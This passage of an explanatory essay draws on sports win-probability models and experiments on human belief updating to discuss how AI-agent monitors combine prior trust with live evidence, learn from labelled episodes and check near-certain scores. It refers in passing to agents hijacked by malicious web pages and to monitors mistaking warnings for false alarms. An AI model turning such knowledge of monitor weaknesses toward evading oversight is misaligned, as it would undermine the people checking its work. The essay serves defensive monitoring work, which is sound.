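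Stern's formula gives a stronger reason to let the weight depend on the lead. The college basketball model uses a standard deviation of 10 points for the final margin. Suppose a team with a 40% chance of winning before the game leads by 20 at half-time. The score alone implies a 99.8% chance of winning, and Stern's formula, which also accounts for the team's strength, gives 99.6%. An equally weighted average of the pre-game and live estimates gives only 70%. The average would need nearly all its weight on the live estimate to get close to 99.6%.

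Now suppose a team had an 80% chance of winning before the game and is level at half-time. The score alone implies 50% and Stern's formula gives 72%, so the pre-game forecast should have about 75% of the weight. Both games are at half-time but need different weights, so the weight has to depend on the strength of the evidence as well as the time left.

### When the pre-game forecast helped

Over the two NBA test seasons, adding the pre-game forecast lowered the Brier score from 0.1697 to 0.1598. The improvement shrank as games went on, as these scores for 2018–19 show:

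| Minutes left | Live estimate only | With pre-game forecast | ESPN's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.1761 | 0.1702 | 0.1666 |
| 12 | 0.1194 | 0.1168 | 0.1181 |
| 6 | 0.0935 | 0.0927 | 0.0931 |
| 3 | 0.0775 | 0.0773 | 0.0769 |
| 1 | 0.0537 | 0.0537 | 0.0536 |

With a minute left, the forecast no longer made any difference. The improvement averaged 0.0099 over whole games, which was larger than at half-time in either season, so much of the benefit came in the first half.

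The sports network ESPN publishes its model's probabilities but not its method. The model's overall score of 0.1582 was slightly better than the 0.1598 of Maddox and colleagues, even though they had the advantage of tuning their weights on the test seasons. ESPN's model scored clearly better at half-time but worse with 12 and 6 minutes left in both seasons. A better pre-game forecast could explain this pattern, but nobody outside ESPN can check without knowing the method.

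Maddox and colleagues tested replacing the TeamRankings probabilities in their model with ones based on Elo, a system that raises a team's rating after a win and raises it more if the win was unexpected. Before games, TeamRankings had a Brier score of 0.2167 and Elo 0.2179. Over whole games, the combined model scored 0.1598 with TeamRankings and 0.1605 with Elo. More than half of TeamRankings' advantage remained, but it was small compared with the benefit of having any forecast of this quality.

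The forecast helped more in college basketball, where it lowered the Brier score by about 10% to 11%, compared with 6% in the NBA. College teams probably differ more in strength (one game in the data ended 116–12), so a forecast that can identify mismatches is more useful there.

The 2016 college final shows that a live estimate can bring in a prior of its own. North Carolina, the nominal home team, played Villanova at a neutral stadium, and the pre-game forecast gave it a 49% chance. It led by 5 at half-time, and models without the forecast put its chances at around 85%. Those models had learned from games in which the home team won 67% of the time, so they credited North Carolina with a home advantage it did not have. The equal-weight average at half-time comes to 67%. Stern's formula gives about 75%, so the live estimate was too high and the average was probably too low. (Villanova won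 with a shot at the buzzer, which does not settle which estimate was better.)

### Weights that change during a match

A weight can be fitted without choosing a formula for it in advance. *Who Will Win It?* (Robberechts, Van Haaren and Davis, 2019) divides soccer matches into 100 slices and lets the importance of each input vary from slice to slice. Its model predicts how many more goals each team will score, using inputs including the gap between the teams' Elo ratings, the goals so far and any red cards.

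Fitting every slice separately would leave very few examples of rare events, such as a red card in the second minute. It could also make the forecast jump when nothing had happened. Robberechts and colleagues therefore tie each coefficient to its value in the slice before, so it can only change gradually. Their paper, *A Bayesian Approach to In-Game Win Probability* (2021), gives the example of Pro Football Reference's model, which switches methods with five minutes left. In a tied game between even teams, the switch moves the win probability from 50% to 77% in one second. A monitor that changed its weights in stages could similarly raise an alarm at a stage boundary even if the agent had done nothing new.

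The researchers describe team strength as most informative early in a match and events on the pitch as most informative near the end. However, the main change in the fitted effect of the rating gap on the scoring rate was that it became more uncertain as the match went on. This fits Stern's account, in which the difference in strength does not fade. On 48 World Cup matches, the website FiveThirtyEight's model did better than theirs early on, thanks to better pre-match ratings, and about the same near the end.

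In tennis, Xie and Muppidi (2026), in *Forecasting the Winner of a Live Tennis Match*, fitted the number of pseudo-observations directly. They estimate a player's chance of winning a point on serve as:

n / (n + κ) × rate in this match + κ / (n + κ) × pre-match rate

Here n is the number of points the player has served so far, and κ is the number of imaginary points the pre-match rate counts as. If a player with a pre-match rate of 70% wins nine of the first ten points served, the estimate rises to 70.3% when κ is 640 and to 74% when κ is 40.

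The best-fitting κ was 640 a quarter of the way through a match, 160 at the halfway point and 40 at three-quarters. This drop is odd, because n grows during the match and would shift weight to the live rate even if κ stayed the same. In a match of average length, the live rate's weight at these three points is roughly 3%, 22% and 63% with the fitted values, compared with 13%, 22% and 30% with a constant κ of 160.

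Early serving may be a poor guide to the rest of a match, but the fit is not strong evidence of this. Xie and Muppidi tried only five values of κ, of which 40 was the lowest and 640 the highest. Updating the serve rates also had little effect on how often the model picked the winner. Halfway through a match, it was right 79.5% of the time with updating and 80.5% without. Three-quarters of the way through, it was right 87.2% of the time with updating and 86.5% without. With 975 test matches, differences this small could be due to chance.

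The value of the pre-match ratings was much clearer. Compared with using the score alone, they raised accuracy by 7.2 percentage points after a quarter of the match, 3.5 at halfway and 1.0 at three-quarters.

### Averaging probabilities or adding log-odds

Averaging did acceptably well in basketball partly because most pre-game probabilities are moderate. Trust in an agent can be far more extreme. Suppose a monitor starts from even odds, reads an agent's actions and puts the chance of misbehaviour at 99%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 99. Adding log-odds, as Bayes' rule does, gives very different answers from an equal-weight average:

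| Prior chance of misbehaviour | Average of prior and 99% | Adding log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54.5% | 92% |
| 1% | 50.0% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 49.6% | 9% |
| 0.0001% | 49.5% | 0.01% |

By Laplace's rule, the last two priors correspond to about a thousand and a million clean runs. The extra 999,000 runs change the average by less than a tenth of a percentage point. With equal weights, the result cannot fall below half of the live estimate, however strong the evidence behind the prior.

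A different fixed weight would not solve the problem. To match Bayes' rule, the live estimate would need a weight of 9% for the agent with the 0.1% prior and 84% for an agent with a 5% prior.

More generally, Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that if two different forecasts are both calibrated, any weighted average of them is not. The average also lacks sharpness, meaning that it stays too far from 0% and 100%. This can help when the individual forecasts are overconfident, as those of AI monitors often are. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, notes that averaging may improve calibration in that case. But suppose the monitor reports 99% when the evidence justifies a likelihood ratio of only 4. With a 0.1% prior, the correct answer is then 0.4%, while the average is still about 50%, so correcting the likelihood ratio works far better than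 averaging.

Adding log-odds can also give the wrong answer. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of a coin for which every bias is equally likely. Two forecasters each see one flip land heads, and each raises the chance of heads on tomorrow's flip from 50% to 67%. If they saw the same flip, the combined forecast should stay at 67%, the average of the two. If they saw different flips, it should be 75%, which is higher than the average.

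Adding the log-odds gives 80% in either case, which is too high even for separate flips. Both flips depend on the coin's bias, so they are not independent given tomorrow's result. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) allows for this overlap by multiplying the summed log-odds by a single factor. A factor of 1 leaves the sum unchanged, and a factor of one half averages the log-odds. For the separate flips, the right factor is about 0.79, but choosing it requires knowing how much the evidence overlaps.

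Basketball has a similar overlap, because a team's strength has already affected the score. For the 80% favourite that is level at half-time, adding log-odds gives 80%, averaging gives 65% and Stern's formula gives 72%. For the 40% underdog that leads by 20, adding gives 99.7%, close to Stern's 99.6%, while averaging gives 70%. In these two examples, averaging errs most when the live evidence is overwhelming, and adding errs more when the evidence is weak and part of the game covered by the prior has already been played.

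Unlike a pre-game forecast, a prior on whether an agent is malicious keeps its weight as time passes, so the main danger in adding it to the monitor's report is counting it twice, which happens when the monitor's 99% already reflects the agent's record. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) corrects for this when two calibrated reports start from the same prior and rest on independent evidence, by multiplying their odds and dividing once by the prior odds. If the monitor started from the 0.1% prior and arrived at 99%, combining its report with the prior in this way leaves the answer at 99%. Without that division, the answer would fall to 9%, and a serious warning would look like a probable false alarm.

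## Super Bowl LI: near-certainty that proved wrong

The weighting methods described so far mostly take the live estimate as given. This is riskiest near 0% and 100%, where an error of a few percentage points can change the odds greatly. Moving a forecast from 50% to 51% multiplies the odds by 1.04, but moving it from 0.2% to 1.2% multiplies them by six. The best-known sports dispute over such forecasts is about Super Bowl LI, the NFL championship game of 5 February 2017.

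### The game and the published forecasts

Bleacher Report listed the New England Patriots as three-point favourites over the Atlanta Falcons. The betting odds it quoted imply about a 59% chance, excluding the bookmaker's margin, that New England would win. Atlanta led 28–3 with 8:30 left in the third quarter. New England then scored 25 points in a row to tie the game and won 34–28 in overtime, taking its only lead with the winning touchdown.

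Published estimates of Atlanta's chance of winning vary with the model and the point in the game. theScore's *Falcons blew 98 percent odds of winning Super Bowl LI* (2017) and Inpredictable's *Judging Win Probability Models* (2018) report ESPN's figures. numberFire's *The Win Probability Changes From Super Bowl LI Were Mind-Blowing* gives the site's own live estimates, and Rosenthal's *The Debrief* (2017) cites a figure without naming the model.

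| Score and moment | Forecaster | Atlanta's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 28–3, 8:30 left in the third quarter | ESPN | 96.4% |
| 28–3, just after Atlanta's touchdown | numberFire | 97.6% |
| 28–3, New England facing fourth down | ESPN | 99.7% |
| 28–9, about two minutes left in the third quarter | ESPN | 98.9% |
| 28–12, 9:44 left in the fourth quarter | not named | 99.6% |

Other models also put Atlanta's chance of winning above 99% when it led 28–3. Pelechrinis reports that late in the third quarter, Pro Football Reference gave New England a 1 in 1,000 chance and ESPN gave it 1 in 500. His own model never put New England's chance below 2.1%.

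### The same position in the normal model

Readers can check the 28–3 position by hand using Pro Football Reference's version of Stern's bell-curve model. With 23.5 minutes left, the standard deviation of the remaining margin is 8.4 points, and New England's three-point pregame advantage has shrunk to 1.2. The expected result is therefore an Atlanta win by 23.8 points, and New England needs a swing of 2.8 standard deviations. Its chance of winning is about 0.24%, or one in 420.

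ESPN gave Atlanta a 96.4% chance of winning, which left New England with 3.6%, or one in 28. The odds implied by the two forecasts for the same position differ by a factor of about 16.

The pre-game forecast cannot explain this gap between the models. Without the spread, the normal model gives New England a 0.15% chance of winning instead of 0.24%, so the spread multiplies its odds by only 1.6. That is about 2 decibans, while the models differ by 12. The spread alone would lift New England's chance to 3.6% only if bookmakers had made it a 25-point favourite.

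The disagreement is therefore about how safe a 25-point lead is. For the normal model to give 3.6% with the actual spread, the standard deviation for the last 23.5 minutes would have to be 13.2 points, nearly as much as for a full game. The variation is likely to be somewhat higher than the model allows, because a team that is far behind takes risks it would otherwise avoid, but 13.2 points is much higher.

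After New England's next touchdown, the gap between the forecasts was a factor of about two, down from 16. In the normal model, New England's chance rose to about 0.6%, because the six points mattered more than the six and a half minutes it took to score them. ESPN's figure fell from 3.6% to 1.1%. Anyone comparing the models two minutes before the end of the quarter would have thought they broadly agreed.

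### Critics and defenders

In a Fox News column the next day, Chase (2017) called the probabilities nonsense. He argued that the models left out New England quarterback Tom Brady, the team's Super Bowl experience, and the pressure on Atlanta once its lead began to shrink.

Bettors knew about Brady, so the spread already reflected how good he was in general. Chase's argument is stronger as a claim about comebacks. If New England was only slightly better than Atlanta on average but unusually good when far behind, neither the spread nor the scoreboard would show it. But a team that good seldom falls 25 points behind, so there is little evidence either way.

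One of Chase's examples supports the models. He mocks a forecast that gave New England only a 24% chance of winning when it had the ball one yard from the end zone with 1:25 left. New England was eight points behind, so it needed a touchdown and a two-point conversion to tie, then a win in overtime. If the touchdown was certain and the other two steps each had a 50% chance, its chance of winning was 25%.

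In *Is win probability broken?*, Carleton questions whether past games are comparable to this one. A model can look up how often teams in a given position went on to win, but this game was a Super Bowl. Most teams that trail by 25 points are probably weaker than their opponents, but New England had been the favourite.

The defenders relied on the historical record. Mike Kania of Sports Reference, which runs Pro Football Reference, told The Ringer's *The Real Super Bowl Loser?* that 28–3 was "still a very, very safe lead". numberFire counted 433 games in 20 years in which a team trailed by at least 25 points in the third quarter. Two of those teams won, and one of them was New England in this game. Including this game doubled the estimated win rate from 0.23% to 0.46%.

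HotAir's *The Super Bowl wasn't really like the election* (2017) reprints part of a FiveThirtyEight analysis that used a slightly different group of games. Since 1999, excluding this Super Bowl, 364 teams had trailed by 24 to 27 points at some point in the third quarter, and three of them (0.8%) had won. The two counts overlap heavily, yet one rate is more than three times the other. FiveThirtyEight's writer guessed that the models had underestimated New England's chances, partly because of Brady, but still thought a win had been very unlikely.

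Both counts also combine teams in very different positions. For evenly matched teams, the normal model gives a team trailing by 24 at the start of the third quarter about a 0.6% chance of winning, and a team trailing by 27 at the end of it about 0.003%. If all 364 teams had been in the better of these positions, the model would predict about two comebacks. There were three, so the model may overstate the safety of large leads, but so few comebacks are weak evidence.

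### What one result is worth

Rare events must sometimes happen, and this is a common defence of the models. But as Inpredictable points out, the same defence would excuse any forecast short of complete certainty.

New England's win was about 15 times as probable under ESPN's 3.6% forecast as under a 0.24% forecast, so on its own it is fairly strong evidence for ESPN's figure. But each lead that holds is weak evidence for the 0.24% forecast, with a likelihood ratio of 1.035, so about 80 held leads cancel one comeback. People argued about this game because the lead was lost, and the 25-point leads that held got no such attention. In FiveThirtyEight's 364 games, the 361 held leads and three comebacks together favour 0.24% over 3.6% by about 67 to 1, although a rate near 0.8% fits better than either.

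The same selection affects any forecast that people remember because it failed. Pipping and Wyner (2025), in *A Paradox of Blown Leads*, simulated 10,000 games between equal teams and found that in half of them, the losing team's win probability had peaked at 66% or higher. In 645 real NFL games with spreads under two points, the corresponding figure was 67%. A team that reaches 67% should still lose only a third of the time, even though half the losing teams in those NFL games had once reached at least 67%.

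Their later paper, *The Blown Lead Paradox*, gives an exact formula, and a short argument shows where it comes from. Every winner passes 99% on its way to 100%. If forecasts are calibrated, teams that reach 99% win 99 times for every loss. There is therefore one loser that reached 99% for every 99 winners, or one in every 99 games. More generally, the share of games in which the loser reaches a probability x is:

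1/x − 1

This holds when x is at least the favourite's starting probability and the forecast moves without jumps. If the forecast jumps, the share is lower because the forecast can skip over x.

The 2016 NFL season had 267 games, including the playoffs. In seasons of that length, even a perfect model should give an eventual loser at least a 99.8% chance of winning about once every two seasons. Pro Football Reference's model did so at least three times in 2016, in Atlanta's loss and in two San Diego Chargers losses that The Ringer lists at 99.9% and 99.8%. For a calibrated model, the chance of three or more such losses in a given season is below 2%. But The Ringer was writing about 2016 because the season had been so strange, and the chance that at least one season in a dozen would have three or more is closer to one in five.

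The Ringer also reports Pelechrinis's claim that, in 50 games from that season, teams given a 98% chance by Pro Football Reference won only 80% of the time. Chance could not plausibly explain ten losses where one was expected. But nearly every winner reaches 98% before the end, so the 50 games must have been selected from a much larger number, and the article does not explain how he chose them. If he favoured games with late swings, the 80% would be misleading.

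### Checking forecasts near certainty

A fair test fixes the rule for choosing forecasts before anyone knows the results. *The Blown Lead Paradox* takes the first time each team reaches a given probability while time remains on the clock, then compares the average forecast at that moment with how often those teams lost. The data are ESPN's published probabilities for the 2018 to 2024 regular seasons:

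| League and threshold | Cases | Losses implied by the forecasts | Actual losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFL, 90% | 1,974 | 7.6% | 8.5% |
| NFL, 95% | 1,842 | 3.3% | 4.6% |
| NFL, 99% | 1,705 | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| NBA, 95% | 8,663 | 4.2% | 6.5% |
| NBA, 99% | 7,660 | 0.8% | 1.3% |

About 27 NFL teams lost after their forecast win probability reached 99%, where the forecasts implied about 9 would. The gap is 1.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 2.2, so seven seasons of football are barely enough to show that the forecasts were too confident. A broader test of how high losing teams' probabilities rose found no significant problem in the NFL but did find one in the NBA, which had more than four times as many games. ESPN may have changed its model after Super Bowl LI, so these results do not directly test the 96.4% forecast.

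Forecasts can also be too cautious near the end of a game. When the same paper compared forecasts at fixed times, the clear errors were in groups of games where the average forecast was just short of certainty, but every leading team won or every trailing team lost. Similarly, Ruscio and Brady's minimum of 450 seconds made the normal model less extreme and improved it overall, but it left forecasts in the last two minutes too moderate, so they made those more extreme again. Pulling every extreme forecast towards 50% would therefore fix some errors and create others.

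Standard calibration checks can miss the difference between ESPN's 96.4% and the normal model's 99.8%. Ruscio and Brady tested calibration by grouping forecasts into ranges five percentage points wide, as did Pelechrinis. Both figures fall into the same group, so a model could give one figure when the other was correct and still appear well calibrated.

The Brier score has a similar weakness. If New England's true chance was 0.24%, a forecast of 3.6% would raise the expected Brier score by only 0.001. Log loss is more sensitive to extreme mistakes. When New England won, the log loss was 6.0 for the 0.24% forecast and 3.3 for the 3.6% forecast, while the squared errors were 0.995 and 0.929.

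### Many plays, one result

Large leads are rare in the data that models are trained on. According to The Ringer, a team trailed by 25 points in only 12 games in the 2016 season. Each of those games can provide dozens of plays with a large lead, but it has only one result.

Brill and colleagues measured the effect in an invented version of football simple enough to calculate the true win probability exactly. The ball starts at midfield and moves one step left or right on each play with equal probability. When it is two steps from midfield, a touchdown is scored, worth one point, and the ball returns to midfield. The team ahead after 56 plays wins, and a coin toss settles ties.

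The researchers trained decision-tree models, of the kind nflfastR uses, on simulated datasets of about 230,000 plays. Some datasets had all 56 plays from each of 4,101 games, and others had fewer plays per game from more games. The models' error was larger when more plays came from the same game and so shared a result.

A model trained on all 56 plays from each of the 4,101 games was about as accurate as one trained on 128,000 plays from 128,000 separate games. It takes 2,291 games to supply that many plays, which is the 56% of 4,101 mentioned earlier. Each game was therefore worth about 31 independent plays, and keeping only one play per game made the model much worse.

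The loss was greater in smaller datasets:

| Games in the dataset | Equivalent number of games if every play had its own result | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2,050 | 645 | 31% |
| 4,101 | 2,291 | 56% |
| 8,202 | 6,911 | 84% |

Halving the number of games removed 72% of the effective data. This may be partly because a model with plenty of data gains little from more of either kind, so the difference between the two kinds shrinks. Brill and colleagues expect the loss to be worse in real football, which has many more possible situations.

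The models' systematic errors, or bias, were largest early in games. Big early leads are rare, and each early position is labeled with the game's final result, which comes much later.

The researchers then tested how well the bootstrap measures the uncertainty in a model's estimates. The bootstrap retrains the model on random samples of its data and measures how much the estimates vary. Intervals meant to contain the true probability 90% of the time did so only 60% of the time when the method treated plays as independent. Resampling whole games raised this to 71%, and also resampling plays within those games raised it to 76%. To reach 90%, they had to use samples about a third the size of the original dataset, which made the intervals 6.3 percentage points wide on average. They could find that sample size only because they knew the true probabilities, which nobody knows for real games.

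### Monitors trained on labelled episodes

A monitor that learns from completed agent runs has the same kind of data. Suppose an operator has 200 labelled episodes of 100 steps each, and ten of them contain misbehaviour. The training set has 20,000 steps but only 200 outcomes, and all its examples of misbehaviour come from ten episodes. If eight of those involved the same tool, the monitor may learn to treat any use of that tool as a sign of misbehaviour.

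The operator should keep all the steps, because the monitor learns from them what ordinary work looks like, but should split training and test data by episode. If steps from one episode end up in both sets, the monitor can score well by recognising the episode. The operator should also treat the episode as the unit when estimating error, though the simulation suggests even these estimates will be too optimistic.

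Early warnings need particular care. Stopping an agent at step 5 prevents more harm than stopping it at step 95, but if the football result carries over, a monitor trained on final outcomes is also most biased at step 5.

Labelling individual actions would help, for example by recording whether the agent had permission to run each command. Brill and colleagues suggest a similar approach for football, estimating how each play changes the state of the game and then simulating the rest of the game many times. Every play then provides its own result to learn from, but the simulation needs simplifying assumptions, which can introduce errors. Actions by the same agent are also related, so 100 labelled actions from one episode would still provide less information than 100 from separate episodes.

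No training method can make up for having too few outcomes to check a monitor's near-certain estimates. Suppose the monitor gives each of 300 test episodes a 0.1% chance of misbehaviour, and all 300 are clean. The true rate could still be as high as 1%, the upper end of a 95% interval. If a missed case is 300 times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should act when the risk exceeds about 0.33%. That threshold lies between 0.1% and 1%, so the operator cannot tell from this test whether to leave these agents alone.

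## Experiments on people: reacting too much and too little

A person who reviews an AI agent's log must combine what they already knew about the agent with what the log shows, just as the sports models combine a pre-game forecast with the score. Psychologists and economists have studied how well people combine prior knowledge with new evidence, mostly using coloured balls and playing cards, so that they can calculate the correct probability and compare it with people's answers. People predictably react too much to new evidence in some conditions and too little in others.

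### Watching for a change

*Detecting Regime Shifts* (Massey and Wu, 2005) reports experiments in which a computer starts by drawing balls from an urn of mostly red balls. Before each draw, it may switch permanently to an urn of mostly blue balls. Participants see only the colours drawn and have to judge whether the switch has happened. Statisticians call this problem change detection. A monitor faces much the same problem if an agent starts out honest but a malicious web page could hijack it at any step. The chance of a switch before each draw is the hazard rate, and a blue ball corresponds to a suspicious action.

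Massey and Wu varied two features of the system, making 12 conditions. The chance of a switch was 2%, 5%, 10% or 20% per draw. The urns were split 60–40, 75–25 or 90–10, which gives a blue ball a likelihood ratio of 1.5, 3 or 9. If the first ball is blue, the probability that the switch has happened is only 3% in the most stable and noisiest condition (2%, 60–40) but 69% in the least stable and clearest one (20%, 90–10).

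The 40 participants, recruited at the University of Chicago, had typically taken three courses in mathematics or statistics. Each saw 18 sequences of ten balls. The screen always showed the chance of a switch and the contents of the urns. After every ball, participants stated the probability that the switch had happened, and after every sequence they learned whether and when it had. Accurate answers earned more money. Participants earned $11.62 on average, and would have earned $14.23 by using Bayes' rule perfectly.

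When signals were clear and change was frequent, a blue ball should typically have raised the estimate by 23 percentage points, but raised it by only 12. When signals were noisy and change was rare, it should have raised the estimate by 5.6 points, but raised it by 2.2. Massey and Wu measure under-reaction in points, so they count the first case as worse. But as a share of the correct change, the shortfall was slightly larger in the second case, so this comparison gives their theory little support.

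A model fitted to all the estimates gives better evidence. It implies that people treated a likelihood ratio of 1.5 as if it were about 2.1, and a ratio of 9 as if it were about 5.6. They treated a 2% chance of a switch as about 3.4%, and a 20% chance as about 10%. People therefore adjusted to the system in the right direction, but much too little. A tenfold difference between conditions in the true chance of a switch changed the chance they acted on by only a factor of three.

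Massey and Wu call this system neglect. They argue that people respond mainly to the signal and only secondarily to the system that produced it, even when the system's details are on the screen. If people react in much the same way in every system, they will tend to react too strongly where change is rare and signals are noisy, and too weakly where change is common and signals are clear. The theory predicts only this difference between conditions, and is compatible with people reacting too weakly in all of them.

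Careless answers could produce a similar pattern, since someone who should say 95% has far more room to err downwards than upwards. To rule this out, Massey and Wu gave 32 other students different sequences with the same correct answer. For example, the answer is 41% both for three red balls followed by three blue ones when switches are rare and signals weak, and for red, red, blue, red, blue, red when switches are more common and signals clearer. Random error should affect both answers equally, but people gave higher estimates when the balls suggested a change even though switches were rare and signals weak.

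### Estimates and decisions

Another 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball instead of stating a probability. They should have started predicting blue once the blue urn became more likely than the red one. In the most stable and noisy condition, they started when the correct probability of the blue urn was only 11% on average. Two blue balls at the start of a sequence are enough to reach 11%, while it takes seven in a row to pass 50%.

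In the least stable and clearest condition, participants waited until the probability averaged 90%. That figure somewhat overstates their caution. A single blue ball at the start makes it 75% likely that the next ball will come from the blue urn, so even a perfect forecaster would not switch at exactly 50%.

People's reactions also depended on how Massey and Wu asked the question. Those who stated probabilities under-reacted in 11 of the 12 conditions, whereas those who predicted colours changed their predictions 42% more often than a perfect forecaster would have. Massey and Wu suggest that people who give numbers start from their previous estimate and adjust it too little, while a choice between two colours allows no small adjustments. If the same holds for people who oversee agents, a reviewer might be too slow to raise a suspicion score but too quick to press a stop button.

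System neglect was strongest in the first few sequences of the original experiment but persisted to the end. A follow-up, *Learning to detect change* (Li, Massey and Wu, 2013), found that experience improved performance on average, with significant gains in some of 12 environments and virtually none in others. How much people learned depended heavily on how consistent the feedback was. Reviewers of agent logs may seldom find out whether an alarm was justified, which would make it hard for them to learn from experience.

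System neglect predicts the most over-reaction when misbehaviour is rare and most suspicious actions have an innocent explanation, as is the case for most agents. One remedy is to have the reviewer report only what the agent did, and to use a formula to apply the hazard rate and the likelihood ratio. But Massey and Wu gave their participants the exact values of both, and an operator would have to estimate them from past episodes.

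### Weak and strong evidence

The idea of system neglect grew out of an attempt to reconcile two older findings. In the 1960s, Ward Edwards described conservatism, the tendency to revise beliefs too little when new evidence arrives. But Massey and Wu point out that in Edwards's own data, people revised too much when the two possible sources were split only 55–45.

In the early 1970s, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described what looks like the opposite tendency, in which people neglect base rates and judge a case by how well it fits a description. Augenblick and Rabin (2019) give an example in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*. Someone with a 20% prior who sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 should move to 50%. Someone who gives the log prior odds only half their proper weight moves to 67% instead.

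Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019), in *Base-Rate Neglect*, show that a person who neglects base rates at every update may become less confident in a hypothesis after seeing evidence for it. Suppose a monitor is 90% sure that an agent is malicious and then sees new evidence that favors malice with a likelihood ratio of 2. If the monitor halves its log odds before adding the evidence, its estimate falls to 86%, when it should rise to 95%.

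Dale Griffin and Tversky reconciled the two tendencies in 1992 by separating the strength of evidence (how extreme it looks) from its weight (how reliable it is). Suppose a coin is biased 70–30, but nobody knows whether towards heads or tails. Four heads in five flips look more convincing than 32 heads in 60, but they are weaker evidence that the coin favours heads. Only the difference between the numbers of heads and tails matters for this coin. That difference is three in the five flips and four in the 60, which gives likelihood ratios in favour of heads of about 13 and 30. People over-react to small, striking samples and under-react to large, unremarkable ones. Similarly, one dramatic line in an agent's log may sway a reviewer more than a long series of slightly odd actions that together are better evidence.

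Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, looked for where over-reaction turns into under-reaction. Their 500 online participants saw a card from one of two equally likely decks and judged which deck it came from. The decks ranged from almost identical to very different. People over-reacted to cards that pointed to the right deck less than about 64% of the time (a likelihood ratio of about 1.8), and under-reacted to more reliable ones. Most earlier experiments had used stronger signals, which helps explain why under-reaction had seemed to be the rule.

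The curve they fitted is close to the values implied by Massey and Wu's model:

| True likelihood ratio | As people treated it, Massey and Wu | As people treated it, Augenblick and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 9 | 5.6 | 5.0 |

The agreement at the high end is reassuring because the two tasks differ, and only one involves a source that can change. Augenblick and colleagues explain the pattern by imprecise perception. People have only a rough sense of how strong a signal is, so they shift their estimate towards the strength they consider typical. A reluctance to answer "50%" does not seem to explain the over-reaction to weak signals, since 96% of those who saw a card with no information answered exactly 50%.

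People made the same error when buying information. When participants could pay for cards before guessing, most bought at least one card too weak to be worth its price. When the cards were 73% reliable, 81% of participants bought fewer than the three that were worth buying. An operator choosing detectors by intuition could similarly pay for several weak detectors instead of one good one.

### Betting after a surprising goal

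Participants in these experiments had little money at stake and no special knowledge. Live betting provides a test on people with more money at stake and more knowledge. On a betting exchange, people bet against one another, and the odds they agree on imply a probability for each result. When a soccer team scores the first goal of a match, researchers can compare its new implied probability of winning with how often such teams go on to win.

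In *The Role of Surprise*, Choi and Hui (2012) studied betting on 2,017 matches on the exchange Betfair. They measured how surprising a goal was by the gap between the two teams' chances of winning one minute earlier. Bettors generally under-reacted to goals, but they over-reacted to very surprising ones. Suppose a team scores when it was 50 percentage points more likely to win than its opponent, and two minutes later its odds imply an 80% chance of winning. According to Choi and Hui's model, its true chance is about 85%. If the team was instead 60 points less likely to win, and its odds two minutes after the goal imply a 40% chance, its true chance under the model is about 38%.

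These errors were small and brief. Betting against them two minutes after the goal made a 2.8% profit net of commission, but at six minutes the profit was 0.8%, which could have been due to chance. The evidence is weaker for over-reaction than for under-reaction. A simple comparison of expected and actual wins found no significant error after surprising goals, though there were few such goals.

*Informational efficiency and behaviour within in-play prediction markets* (Angelini, De Angelis and Singleton, 2022) also studied first goals on a betting exchange and found the opposite effect of surprise. When an outsider scored late in a match, the market underestimated that team's chances of winning. Since the two studies disagree about the direction of the error, they give no good reason to make a monitor respond more or less strongly to surprising evidence.

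Researchers also disagree about how quickly prices settle after a goal. Choi and Hui recount that Gil and Levitt saw prices drift for 10 to 15 minutes after goals in 50 World Cup matches and concluded that bettors were slow to react. Croxson and Reade replied that even perfectly efficient prices should drift, because a 1–0 lead becomes safer as time runs out. Stern's formula also treats a lead as safer when less time remains. Similarly, if a suspicion score includes what the agent might still do, it may keep moving after an incident even when the monitor isn't slow.

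### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin devised a test of how people update their beliefs that does not require a model of how goals or other evidence arise. It relies on the fact that rational forecasters cannot predict the direction of their next change of mind. If someone expects their forecast tomorrow to be 15% on average, their forecast today should already be 15%.

The test compares two quantities. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a probability p over time. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a rational forecaster:

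average movement = average fall in uncertainty

When the probability moves one step from p to p′, the squared change minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2p − 1)(p − p′). This difference averages zero because p′ equals p on average. The same is true of every later step, so the two totals match on average over any stretch of time.

Take a forecast that starts at 10%, where uncertainty is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Suppose that the first piece of evidence either clears the agent or raises the probability of misbehaviour to 50%, and that the second settles the question:

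| Path of the probability | How often it occurs | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| 10% → 0% | 80% | 0.01 |
| 10% → 50% → 0% | 10% | 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.41 |
| 10% → 50% → 100% | 10% | 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.41 |

The average movement is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.41 = 0.09, which equals the initial uncertainty. But each path has a movement of either 0.01 or 0.41, so a fifth of the time this rational forecaster's movement is more than four times the average.

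We can therefore prove almost nothing from one path. Augenblick and Rabin show that from a 10% start, a rational forecaster's movement will exceed 1.64 less than 5% of the time, however the evidence arrives. A score would have to move between 10% and 50% eleven times to pass that limit. There is no matching lower limit, because a forecast can fall from 10% to zero in tiny steps as nothing bad happens.

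The test becomes informative over many paths. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to forecasts of 291 geopolitical events by 3,408 volunteers, whose probabilities moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. The win probabilities on the baseball website FanGraphs moved 7% too little. Betfair prices for several sports moved about 5% too much, or 1% once the researchers removed very small trades. The excess for soccer alone was also 1%, so prices were close to efficient by this measure. Choi and Hui's results are compatible with this, since errors lasting about five minutes could have little effect on the total for a match.

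An average can still look good when errors in opposite directions cancel out. Augenblick and colleagues split data from more than 20,000 sporting events by the time left. Prices moved too much early on, when each piece of news is weak evidence about the result, and too little near the end, when news is more decisive. This matches their findings with cards, although in the sports data they had to use the time left as a stand-in for the strength of the evidence.

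### Auditing a monitor without labels

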